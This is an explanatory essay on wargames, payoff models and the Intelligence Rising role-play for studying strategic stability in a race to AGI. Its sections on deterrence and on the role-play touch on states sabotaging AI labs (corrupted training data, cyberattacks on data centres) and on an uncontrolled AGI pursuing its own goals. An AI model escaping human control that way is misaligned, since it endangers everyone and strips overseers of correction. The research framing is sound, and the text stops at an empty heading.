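# Wargames and adversarial simulation in the study of strategic stability with advanced AI

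## What a wargame is and what strategic stability means

A wargame is a structured exercise in which players make decisions for opposing sides in an imagined conflict and then face the consequences, without using real forces. The modern form dates from Prussia in the 1820s, and armed forces almost everywhere had accepted it by the mid-twentieth century, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017). Researchers now use wargames to study how advanced AI would affect strategic stability, which is roughly a condition where rivals have little reason to strike first or race for new weapons.

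Researchers use games because they have little other evidence. Nobody has fought a nuclear war in which both sides had the weapons, which Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, call the "0-n problem". No race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, has finished either. Researchers can study past sanctions to learn whether sanctions work, but they have no past cases to show whether an AI race would end in an attack. Even on the narrower question of AI in nuclear forces, Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, concedes that it is too early for an empirical assessment. A game provides an invented case in which people make decisions.

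A wargame produces evidence about human judgement. Panda and Reddie think it reveals players' professional habits and tolerance for risk, which they might never mention in an interview, better than a survey does, because players' choices have consequences inside the game. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* likewise requires that people make decisions, face opposition and respond to the results. A computer simulation in which nobody makes decisions does not meet this definition. Strictly, neither does a crisis played out between language models, which are AI systems trained on text that can take a role and choose moves. Researchers still run such games, though Panda and Reddie object that they yield data about the models and very little about people.

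Many games about AI are tabletop exercises, short wargames in which players mainly talk through a scenario. These are borderline cases of wargaming. If an exercise has no adversary and no decision changes what happens next, it is a discussion of a scenario and not a wargame.

### One turn of a game

Suppose that Red and Blue are nuclear-armed rivals, and Red has sent warships to surround an island Blue has promised to defend. The players sit in separate rooms. The blue team plays the home side (in a cyber contest, the defender) and the red team plays the adversary or attacker. The control team, also known as the white cell, sits in a third room and runs the game, supplies its events and rules on what the players' moves achieve. "Red team" has a second meaning, which causes some confusion. The UK Ministry of Defence reserves the term for a group that looks for flaws in its own organisation's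 plans, and uses "red cell" for the people playing the enemy.

The turn opens with a briefing in which Control tells Blue that the software monitoring Red's missile bases went blank overnight for forty minutes, that engineers suspect an intrusion, and that the team must decide what to do in the next twelve hours. Red gets a different briefing, which says that Blue's fleet has left port and that Red's spies deny any part in the blackout. Burns's *War Gamers’ Handbook*, a US Naval War College manual, calls this a closed game because each side knows only what it realistically would, whereas in an open game everyone sees everything.

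Blue's players then discuss what to do. The one playing defence minister wants to scatter the bombers from two large bases to a dozen small airfields, so that a single strike cannot destroy them all. The foreign minister worries that Red will take this for the first step of an attack. A note-taker writes the argument down. The player acting as president decides to scatter the bombers and send Red's leader a private message explaining why.

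Blue writes its orders on a move sheet, along with the reasons for them. Red has meanwhile ordered its mobile missile launchers out of their garrisons, for much the same reason. (Here the two sides move at once; in other games they alternate.)

The next step is adjudication, which means deciding what results from the moves. The bombers can plainly fly, but the message may not reach Red's leader in time, so control borrows a dice rule from *Wargaming. Practitioner's Guide*, a Polish handbook. An action succeeds on a roll of seven or more with two dice, a 58.3% chance. Each good argument for success lowers the number needed by one, and each good argument against raises it by one. Blue offers three arguments: the hotline works, the ambassador knows Red's leader, and Blue sent a similar notice before last year's exercise. Control accepts all three, then objects that Red's officials distrust anything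 arriving by wire after the blackout. Blue now needs five or more, a five in six chance, but rolls a four, so the message does not reach Red's leader in time.

That determines the next briefing, in which Blue learns that Red's launchers are on the road and Red learns that Blue's bombers have scattered without explanation. The clock moves on twelve hours and the second turn begins.

After the last turn, all the players meet for a debrief. Blue's players explain that they moved the bombers to protect them. Red's players say they saw preparations for a strike and would have waited if they had had the message. Panda and Reddie regard this conversation as essential. In this game, analysts can learn only from the debrief that neither side meant to attack, since the move sheets just show both sides raising their alert levels. Analysts may also score the moves on an escalation ladder, an ordered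 list of actions from mild to extreme, on which scattering bombers ranks above a diplomatic protest and well below a missile launch.

One unlucky roll shaped the whole second turn, and a different method of adjudication would have produced a different crisis. The UK Ministry of Defence lists four methods. In free adjudication, experts judge the result. Under that method, a retired ambassador on the control team might well have ruled that the message got through. Rigid adjudication applies fixed rules and data, while semi-rigid adjudication lets an umpire overrule them. In consensual adjudication, players and umpires agree on the outcome. The ministry also warns against nudging results towards the average, because that hides how exposed a plan is to bad luck.

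Umpires' rulings are harder to base on evidence in wargames about advanced AI. An umpire can look up how far a bomber flies, but there are no records of what an AGI could do to an air-defence network. The ruling therefore depends on what the game's designers already believe, and readers of the results need to know what those beliefs were.

### Training, exploring and testing

Wargames with different purposes can look alike to an observer. A training game is meant to teach its players. Officials practise handling a crisis, make mistakes without real consequences and learn whom to call about what. The instructor can also see what the players have not understood, but steering play towards a lesson shapes the result, which makes it poor evidence about anything else.

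Planners use an exploratory game to find what they have missed in a problem that nobody understands well. In 1905 the British general James Grierson spent five months gaming a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to ship the army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels, but in the game only 22 were running by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. A single game can reveal a problem like this, but it can't establish how likely any outcome is, because other players might have made completely different choices. NATO Allied Command Transformation therefore warns that wargames do not predict and that nobody can reproduce one exactly.

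To test a hypothesis, researchers play the same game many times, or with many players, and change one thing. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, describes a 2023 experiment of this kind. The researchers randomly split experienced national security professionals into two groups and gave both the same crisis and the same papers, except for the intelligence estimate of the rival's AI. If the groups then behave differently by more than chance would explain, the estimate is the likely cause. This is the only one of the three designs that can isolate a cause, but it can restrict what players do. CSIS had its players choose from a menu of 24 options so that it could compare their answers statistically, which meant they could not surprise anyone with an unlisted move.

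Even a clean experimental result does not establish external validity, which is how far a result from a game or experiment holds in the real world. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable with each other, but it does not make either group resemble a real cabinet making decisions in a crisis.

### Who moves for the adversary

In a two-sided game, like the one above, both teams devise their own moves and must respond to each other's. This is the best setting for observing how each side's fear increases the other's, but it is bad for comparing games, because by the third turn each one has developed into a different crisis.

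A one-sided game has no opposing team. All the players belong to one side or examine one point of view, and the control team presents them with events such as a flood, a failed satellite, or a statement from a foreign government.

The one-and-a-half-sided game is a compromise in which players face a rival who appears to react to them but whose moves the designers have scripted in advance. CSIS used this design, and its players did not know that the rival state would escalate whatever they did. Every group therefore faced the same provocations. The drawback is that the next attack comes even if players offer a compromise, so the game can show whether people try to calm a crisis but not whether they would have succeeded.

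Handbooks use the label "one-and-a-half-sided" differently. *Strategic Wargaming Series Handbook* (Markley, 2015), written for the US Army War College, classes a game with scripted events as one-sided and uses the extra half to mean events that the control team makes up during play. In the Polish guide, a facilitator likewise improvises Red's moves. The difference matters when comparing results, because an improvising umpire brings back much of the variation that a script removes.

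### The meanings of stability

Neither side in the invented crisis wanted a war, but each moved its weapons because it feared the other might strike, and each move gave the other more to fear. Thomas Schelling, the American strategist who worked out the theory in 1960, called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Crisis stability is the part of strategic stability that concerns this pressure to strike first during a confrontation. In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, Acton (2013) counts a crisis as stable if neither side has, or believes it has, an incentive to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to. If all of Blue's bombers sit at two bases, Red can destroy them by firing first, and both sides know it. Red gains very little by firing first if Blue keeps the same warheads on submarines that Red cannot find, because Blue can then hit back after absorbing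 an attack, which is called a second-strike capability.

Arms-race stability concerns the pressure to build more weapons in peacetime. If Red develops missiles accurate enough to hit Blue's silos, Blue builds more silos, Red builds more missiles, and the race is unstable even if no crisis ever comes. When both sides trust their submarines to survive, neither has that reason to build. Acton treats the two kinds of stability as one phenomenon on different timescales, and there are historical examples across the range. When two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American coast in August 1978, the United States raised the alert at five bomber bases and dispersed planes from them. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that Washington had studied a first strike the summer before, and this partly prompted his decision to put missiles in Cuba.

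Strategic stability usually means that two conditions hold, which Kurita sets out in *Revisiting Strategic Stability*: in a crisis, nuclear-armed adversaries see nothing to gain from striking first, and neither has a reason to enlarge its arsenal. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a narrower definition, the absence of incentives for a first nuclear strike (Carnegie Endowment, 2019). The American arms-control negotiator Edward Warner, cited by Acton, found that others use the phrase much more broadly, for the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear states or even for peaceful and harmonious relations in general. When a wargame is said to show instability, the word may therefore refer to nuclear use, any armed conflict, or only a worsening of relations, and it is worth checking which.

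Some strategists reject the concept of strategic stability. Stephen Prowse and Albert Wohlstetter complained in 1988 that it assumes countries attack mainly because they misread each other, when wars have political causes. Acton agrees about the causes but keeps the concept, because once relations have broken down, for whatever reason, it still matters whether fear of being hit first leads a country to attack. That seems right, and it limits what any study of stability can claim, since such a study covers only one of several ways wars start. Acton also notes that Cold War analysts put great effort into mathematical models of missile accuracy and silo hardness because they could measure those things. The models left out panic, bad advice and misperception, which can at least occur in games with human players.

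Defensive stability is a looser term whose usage varies. Its most useful sense for AI is a condition in which defenders can withstand attacks well enough that attacking gains little. If Blue's engineers can restore the power grid within an hour of any intrusion, Red has little reason to break in. But while protecting a state's retaliatory weapons tends to calm a crisis, protecting its cities from the other side's retaliation can make the crisis worse. Acton describes the fear that missile interceptors could "mop up" whatever survived a first strike, and a country with such interceptors might find striking first more attractive.

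### How advanced AI might change the picture

Much of the worry is that leaders will have too little time to decide. Horowitz describes how AI could speed up conventional fighting until leaders fear losing before they have made a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might then adopt launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report incoming missiles but before any land, or give commanders launch authority in advance. Horowitz also notes that leaders dislike limiting their own options, and that American policy in 2022 committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions. The strength of this counterargument probably depends on how safe a government thinks its second-strike forces are.

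Opaque advice is a separate problem, because a system may recommend an action or report an attack on grounds that nobody in the room can check. People under pressure are prone to automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine and no longer checking it for errors. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning a malfunction and reported it as one. The fear is that an officer in his position would now defer to the system. Any newer system would also have learned from simulated attacks, because there are no real ones to train it on. CSIS argues instead that algorithms which reduce uncertainty should support deterrence. Both views could be true, of different systems.

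AI may also strengthen both cyberattack and cyberdefence. A model that finds software flaws can help intruders exploit them or engineers repair them, so the effect on stability depends on who acts first and what the software controls. Intrusions into early-warning or command networks are the worst case, because a state that suddenly loses these networks may assume an attack has begun. Horowitz adds that surveillance poses a related danger, because drones, undersea sensors and pattern-recognition software could together track the mobile launchers and submarines a state needs to retaliate. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) expect new technologies to create incentives for pre-emption where those technologies achieve effects that once required nuclear weapons, but they acknowledge that rivals may use the same technologies to restore the balance.

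The remaining fear is about who reaches AGI first, more than about any particular weapon. If getting there first gives a state a lasting edge over its rivals, known as a first-mover advantage, a state that expects to come second has a motive to sabotage or bomb the leader's laboratories while it still can. This attack would be preventive, because it targets a more distant danger than the seemingly imminent attack that prompts pre-emption. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) cites a version of this idea from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang as an example of the hype around military AI.

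*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), an essay collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, contains differing views on how seriously to take this. James Fearon doubts that AGI could ever enable a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power, because the defender could use decoys and other means of delivery, and the attacker could never rehearse the actual strike. That may not remove the danger, because, as Karl Mueller's essay explains, leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, and a mistaken belief can start a war as well as a correct one. Sarah Kreps thinks the dangerous period is a long, murky approach to AGI in which nobody knows who is ahead, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks the danger is the hurry, because competitors who are afraid of losing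 cut corners on safety and security.

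## Mathematical models of arms races and first strikes

In the invented crisis, each side's precautions alarmed the other, a spiral that political scientists call the security dilemma. It is worst when neither side can tell whether the other's weapons are for attack or defence, as with AI tools that find software flaws.

Game theorists reduce arms races and first strikes to two countries with two choices each, and assign a number to how much each country values each outcome. Models this small leave out most of international politics, but their assumptions are explicit, whereas wargame designers often build the same assumptions into their scenarios without writing them down.

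### The race as a two-by-two game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. One of them is certain to reach AGI first. The winner receives a payoff of A and the other country receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents accidents, misuse or great-power conflict. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates wins with probability x, which is less than one half.

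Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a country that is the only cautious one wins one race in four. One country's expected payoffs are then as follows.

| What happens | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| This country accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
| The rival accelerates alone | 30 | 10 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

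When the cost is 10, a country does better by accelerating. It gets 70 rather than 60 if its rival holds back, and 50 rather than 30 if its rival accelerates. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although they would have got 60 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. Each side can put little trust in the other's promise of restraint, since each gains by breaking its own.

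When the shared cost c is 30, accelerating alone yields only 50, so a country that trusts its rival has no reason to cheat. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. The game becomes a stag hunt once c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is what a country gains by accelerating against a cautious rival before counting the shared cost, and is 20 in this example.

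Restraint can hold in a stag hunt, but if the rival accelerates, the cautious country gets 10 when it could have had 30. With these payoffs, a country can expect to do better by holding back only if it is more than two-thirds sure its rival will too. This is why Abraham and colleagues want each country to be able to verify what the other is doing.

The results depend heavily on the assumption that one reckless country is enough to create the full risk of disaster, so a country gains nothing from caution once its rival has accelerated. If a second reckless project raised the risk further, which seems at least as plausible, a country might do better to stay cautious even against a rival it distrusted. Abraham and colleagues list this among the changes that could alter their results.

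They also study a version with many rounds, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round and countries earn ordinary returns on their AI investments while they wait. Suppose the game is a prisoner's dilemma and the two countries agree to hold back unless one cheats, after which both accelerate permanently. If AGI is probably many rounds away, the agreement can survive as long as the countries earn more in the meantime when both hold back than when both accelerate. This may not be true, because faster development may also bring in revenue sooner. When AGI seems close, the final prize outweighs those returns and the agreement is harder to keep. Leaders might therefore stop cooperating just because their forecasts have changed.

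*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China with sabotage among their options. The two countries end up sabotaging each other, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Repeated play, "wonder weapons" and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes all strengthen the rivalry. Conditions for cooperation may appear only when the model includes dangers that accumulate, such as misuse or the spread of the technology.

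### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first AI in which teams can be reckless to different degrees. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

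The size of µ determines how much skill counts. If µ is large, differences in skill decide the race and a team gains little by skipping precautions. If µ is close to zero, recklessness decides the race and every team abandons nearly all its precautions.

The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety, s, by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won one race in n anyway, and in those races it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain, εse/µ, equals the loss, ε/n, when s = µ/(en). The teams settle at this level, a Nash equilibrium, because none can do better by changing its safety alone. If µ/(en) is above 1, all the teams are completely safe.

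With µ set at 2, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, because a team that would probably lose anyway has less to lose by taking risks. But more teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and they rarely win against many rivals. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

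The result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues is that ignorance is safest. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's precautions depend on its margin over the runner-up, so a close race is a dangerous one. (Public knowledge can still be safer than private knowledge when both µ and enmity are low.)

This is compatible with the case for verification, though the two may seem to conflict, because they concern different kinds of knowledge. Teams in the model learn how skilled their rivals are and can respond only by taking more or fewer risks. They cannot inspect each other's precautions or strike a deal. Learning that a rival has kept a safety promise may be reassuring, even though learning that it is two months behind may well be dangerous.

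A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that teams may need some kinds of safety for their AI to work at all, in which case skipping those precautions would slow them down. Abraham and colleagues object instead that the model does not explain why anyone invests in the race to begin with. They point to later models that add sanctions and rewards, the price of computing power, and changes in what competitors know.

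*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), adds the option of waiting. Two states learn about a technology over time, and in each period a state can deploy a version of it or wait to understand it better. The more capable versions are also more dangerous. If the states are very hostile, a close race is less dangerous than one in which a state is behind but near enough to win by cutting corners, because that state takes gambles it would give up if it caught up.

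Safety research can also backfire in this model. Suppose a technology has a 40% chance of causing a disaster and nobody dares use it. Researchers lower the chance to 15%, a lagging state decides the risk is worth taking, and the overall chance of disaster rises from zero to 15%. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements do reduce the total risk.

### When a first strike pays

A country that expects to lose an AI race might attack the leader instead of speeding up its own development. Suppose the country values keeping its autonomy at 100 and being subjugated at 0. If d is the chance that the leader's advantage proves decisive, waiting has an expected value of 100 × (1 − d).

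The country could bomb the rival's data centres. The attack has a 50% chance of success, which is worth only 80 because even a successful attack does some harm to the attacker. If it fails, it starts a war worth −50. The strike is therefore worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × (−50) = 15, and it is better than waiting only if d exceeds 0.85. Even a leader who sees a 60% chance of subjugation should wait, because waiting is worth 40.

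Wargame designers often set d themselves. If the briefing tells players that the first country to build AGI will dominate the others, d is close to 1 and the outcome is largely determined before anyone moves. An attack in such a game is therefore weak evidence that AI races lead to war. This limitation is relevant to role-plays in which, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments that fall behind sometimes use force. It is also relevant to exercises like those in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), where participants who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

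The threshold also depends on the other numbers. James Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI would give a country only limited power to coerce a nuclear state, because that state could respond to threats over vital matters by creating nuclear risks of its own. If so, losing the race might be worth 20 instead of 0. Waiting would then always be worth at least 20, so a strike worth 15 would never be the better choice, even if the country was certain to lose. Alternatively, if a failed strike brought nuclear retaliation, worth −200, the strike would be worth −60, which is worse than subjugation.

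Covert sabotage has a much lower threshold. Suppose hackers have a 20% chance of ruining the rival's work unnoticed, which would be worth 95, and failure leaves the country no worse off than if it had waited. The attempt is then worthwhile whenever d exceeds 0.05. The threshold would be the same for any chance of success above zero, because a failed attempt does the country no harm. Karl Mueller similarly argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that poor odds do little to deter an attack with almost no downside.

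### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a policy on the temptation to strike first. They expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could impose its will on everyone else, and that a state that lost control of such a system would endanger everyone. Its rivals therefore have reason to stop it in either case, and sabotage is fairly easy. Knowing this, each state holds back from a bid for dominance. Hendrycks et al. call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

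Their escalation ladder starts with espionage, then covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then physical attacks, then wider hostilities. They argue that defence is impractical because nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and an underground one could take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars.

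They argue in part that governments in a race will accept very high risks. They think officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this fear of falling behind corresponds to an enmity close to 1.

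The threat of sabotage could restrain a race by making winning less valuable. In the two-by-two game with a cost of 10, the threat would have to cut the gap between first and second place by more than half for mutual restraint to become stable. Whether it could do that depends on some doubtful assumptions.

The threat of sabotage works only if states can tell a bid for dominance from ordinary research. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that states may miss a real breakthrough or commit sabotage over a false alarm. Suppose that one project in fifty is a real bid, and that spies flag 90% of those but also 10% of harmless projects. Then more than four in five alarms would be false. Hendrycks and colleagues are more optimistic about spying. They say an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to watch most companies. They also propose inspections,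 perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site complies. But a government can read a company's messages without learning which advance would be decisive, and the company may not know either.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that the threat is credible. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates their objections that without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory, and that there is no obvious threshold for when to attack. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia. A country that reached superintelligence before being attacked might also be able to block the attack.

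Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that physical attacks are probably unnecessary because cyberattacks would be enough. They recommend methods that leave few traces, and note that training runs go wrong often enough to hide an intrusion. Secrecy helps an attacker who wants to delay a project, but it is less useful for deterrence, since a laboratory that blames its own engineers for a failed run doesn't learn that racing invites sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, even if particular attacks stay secret.

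Mazarr also argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War nuclear deterrence, which was stable because neither superpower could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to do so. This seems to me the most serious objection at the upper rungs of the escalation ladder. At the lower rungs, states can attempt sabotage without penalty, so they seem likely to sabotage each other whether or not anyone is deterred. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will be enough, but in Root's model the sabotage goes ahead and leaves both countries worse off.

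The argument depends on a high value of d. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford lists the claim that superintelligence leads to world domination as the argument's first step. Mazarr expects a long series of small advances, arriving sooner in some fields than in others, so that no single moment offers total power. If that is right, d may never exceed 0.85.

### Riding out the race

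Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage drives an all-out race. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, so that it can avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it.

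Both measures change the first-strike calculation. If spare capacity and better protection cut an attacker's chance of success from 50% to 25%, the strike has a value of −17.5 and is never worthwhile. Effective countermeasures lower d, because a rival's lead is less likely to be decisive against a country that can counter it. Mazarr proposes similar measures, along with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes.

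Resilience is expensive, though. In an essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller points out that a country pays for most defences in advance, and that protecting some targets may achieve little if an attacker can choose others. Hendrycks and colleagues would also object to some of this protection, because they think even rumours of fortified data centres could alarm a rival. They compare such data centres to the missile defences that the superpowers limited by treaty in 1972.

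The disagreement depends on the value of d. A bunker around a country's data centre makes an attack less tempting if the country's lead will be temporary, but it removes the last chance to stop that country if the first to build superintelligence will rule the rest. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a framework for telling temporary leads from self-reinforcing ones, but nobody can observe which kind AGI would bring. Rideout has the advantage of not requiring a confident answer, but it would still fail if a lead became decisive faster than a country could build its countermeasures.

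### What the payoffs leave out

A model lets anyone change one number and see how the result changes. Raising the value of losing from 0 to 20 removed the motive for a strike. No wargame could show this as clearly, because players who decline to attack may have doubted the odds or disliked the idea, and their move sheets would not show which.

Real governments may disagree about the risks and rewards, unlike the countries in the two-by-two game. Suppose Red estimates d at 0.5 and sees no reason to attack, but believes that Blue estimates it at 0.9. Red then expects a strike and may attack first to avoid it, even if neither side's own estimate justifies a war. The first-strike example cannot produce this result because it has only one decision-maker.

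The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker. In practice, an intelligence agency estimates the rival's progress, a military judges whether a strike would work, and private companies may own the laboratories. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control an AGI that an American company had built. If so, they would have less to fear from an American lead than a model with one American player implies.

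A payoff table contains only the moves its author thought of. Mueller describes a move missing from this one, in which China lets the Americans reach AGI first, steals what it can of their research and tries to put the technology to better use. A government with that plan would have good reason not to disrupt the American laboratories' work.

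## Role-playing games about a race to advanced AI

Players in a role-playing game can try moves that the designer never listed, unlike players in a game defined by a payoff table. A team playing China can bribe a rival's engineers, blockade Taiwan or propose a treaty. A facilitator decides what happens, doing the work of a control team more or less alone. The best-documented game of this kind about AI is Intelligence Rising, in which governments and technology companies compete to build the most advanced systems. Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge started it in 2017 as an exercise with no fixed rules. The designers wanted decision-makers to stress-test their assumptions about AI, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a page from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge.

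In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) describe 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours of play. Many of the games went badly for the world, partly because of the rules.

### How a game runs

The four teams are the United States, China, a US company such as Alphabet or Microsoft, and a Chinese company such as Tencent or Baidu. Each turn covers two years, and each team gets two policy actions per turn, which can be anything the players can describe. This limit forces teams to prioritize. For example, a government that uses one action on an election and the other on Taiwan has none left for AI.

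Teams also divide their research capacity among projects on a technology tree, a chart showing which discoveries unlock others. The tree has two lanes, one for AI that handles language and models the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The fourth and last level leads to what the designers call radically transformative AI. This is either an AGI that pursues its own goals or a broad set of AI services that together could change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

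Teams commit to their moves before seeing anyone else's, and they may keep their policy actions or research secret. The facilitator then resolves all the moves at once, often with dice. Each team has scores for its budget and its soft, hard and cyber power, and a separate score for global stability starts at 7 out of 10. New AI products bring "concerns", harmful side effects that lower stability unless a team deals with them. A team that deploys transformative AI rolls dice to determine whether the system is safe, and if it is not, the game ends badly for everyone.

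In one online game that its players later wrote up, the American team spent six years of game time negotiating a pact with China, Alphabet and Tencent to stop most work on making AI more capable and concentrate on safety. China's player signed, but had been secretly building cyber power since the first turn, because a team would win if it stayed three points ahead of all the others in any one kind of power for a full round. When the Americans realized China might win this way, they told Alphabet they would ignore it if Alphabet developed cyber weapons in breach of the pact. Alphabet's player pursued AGI instead, and did so openly, partly because the player hadn't understood how secret moves worked.

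In one game, China attacked Alphabet's headquarters, and the United States responded with nuclear weapons. Alphabet's attempt to build AGI failed on a dice roll. China later deployed a safe system and used it to rule the world.

This outcome is weak evidence that treaties are fragile, because it depended partly on the game's rules, players and facilitator. The victory rule gave the Americans their reason to cheat, and Alphabet might have escaped attention if its player had known the rules better. China's player had been considering only anonymous cyberattacks until the facilitator mentioned in private that other countries would condone military force.

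### What happened across the games

Blocs usually formed along national lines. The players running China and its company spent most of their turns around the same table, although the facilitators had presented them as separate teams. American companies also mostly sided with the US government, but often wanted something in return, such as lighter regulation. They acted without their government's knowledge far more than the Chinese companies did.

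Theft was among the most common events. Teams stole each other's algorithms or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Late in the game, one bloc often led in research while the other led in cyber power, so a successful theft could erase the research lead immediately. Partly for this reason, several teams often reached transformative AI together on the last turn. Each then rolled separately for safety, which made a bad ending more likely. If two systems each have an 80% chance of being safe, there is only a 64% chance that both are.

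In "quite a few games", the bloc in second place attacked the leader to stop it from deploying. These attacks were cyber operations or military strikes, and a few games ended in the use of nuclear weapons. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan to seize its chip factories, which slowed the American companies without stopping them. Fighting never improved the outcome, because it destroyed data centres and safety research and gave the survivors a reason to hurry. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that building up armies was less destabilising than building up cyber power, possibly because everyone could see the armies.

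Safety research alone did not prevent these attacks. In some games, a team did very thorough safety work, but a rival attacked anyway because it feared living permanently under that team's values. A safe AGI might look more threatening to a rival than an unreliable one, because it would do what its owner wanted. The facilitators came to think that a good outcome often requires the sides to agree in advance that the winner will leave the other its autonomy. They admit they don't know how anyone would enforce that agreement once one side had won.

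Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. When one did, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it was complying, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity was not.

The most striking result is that no team ever delayed deploying the final system because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many of these players knew the arguments about AI risk well and, playing company executives, had spent earlier turns lecturing governments about safety. Players sometimes agreed to pause before anyone had built the final system, and those games often ended better.

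### How much the facilitators could remember

Most of these findings come from the facilitators' memories. After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form with a narrative of the main events and a ranking of eleven themes, such as espionage and military threats, but forms exist for only 17 of the 43 games. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client.

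Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher helped design the game and ran all 43 sessions between them. They wrote the study with Alexander Saeri, who had not run any sessions. Saeri gave each of the three their own old forms to read and had them list their observations separately. The three then sorted the observations into clusters together. Listing them separately was a sensible precaution, but the facilitators had been exchanging lessons for years, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that their reflections are not independent.

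Phrases like "most games" and "a large minority" are therefore impressions rather than counts. A game with a nuclear exchange is also easier to remember than an uneventful one, so the people who ran the games could have overestimated the share with attacks.

The finding about deployment is more reliable, since a facilitator would probably remember if even one team had delayed. If the choice came up in forty games with unconnected groups of players and none of them delayed, the true rate of delay among such groups is probably below about 7%. That is a fairly precise estimate of how people behave in Intelligence Rising, but whether real companies would behave the same way depends on how closely their situation resembles the game's.

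### The speed of progress

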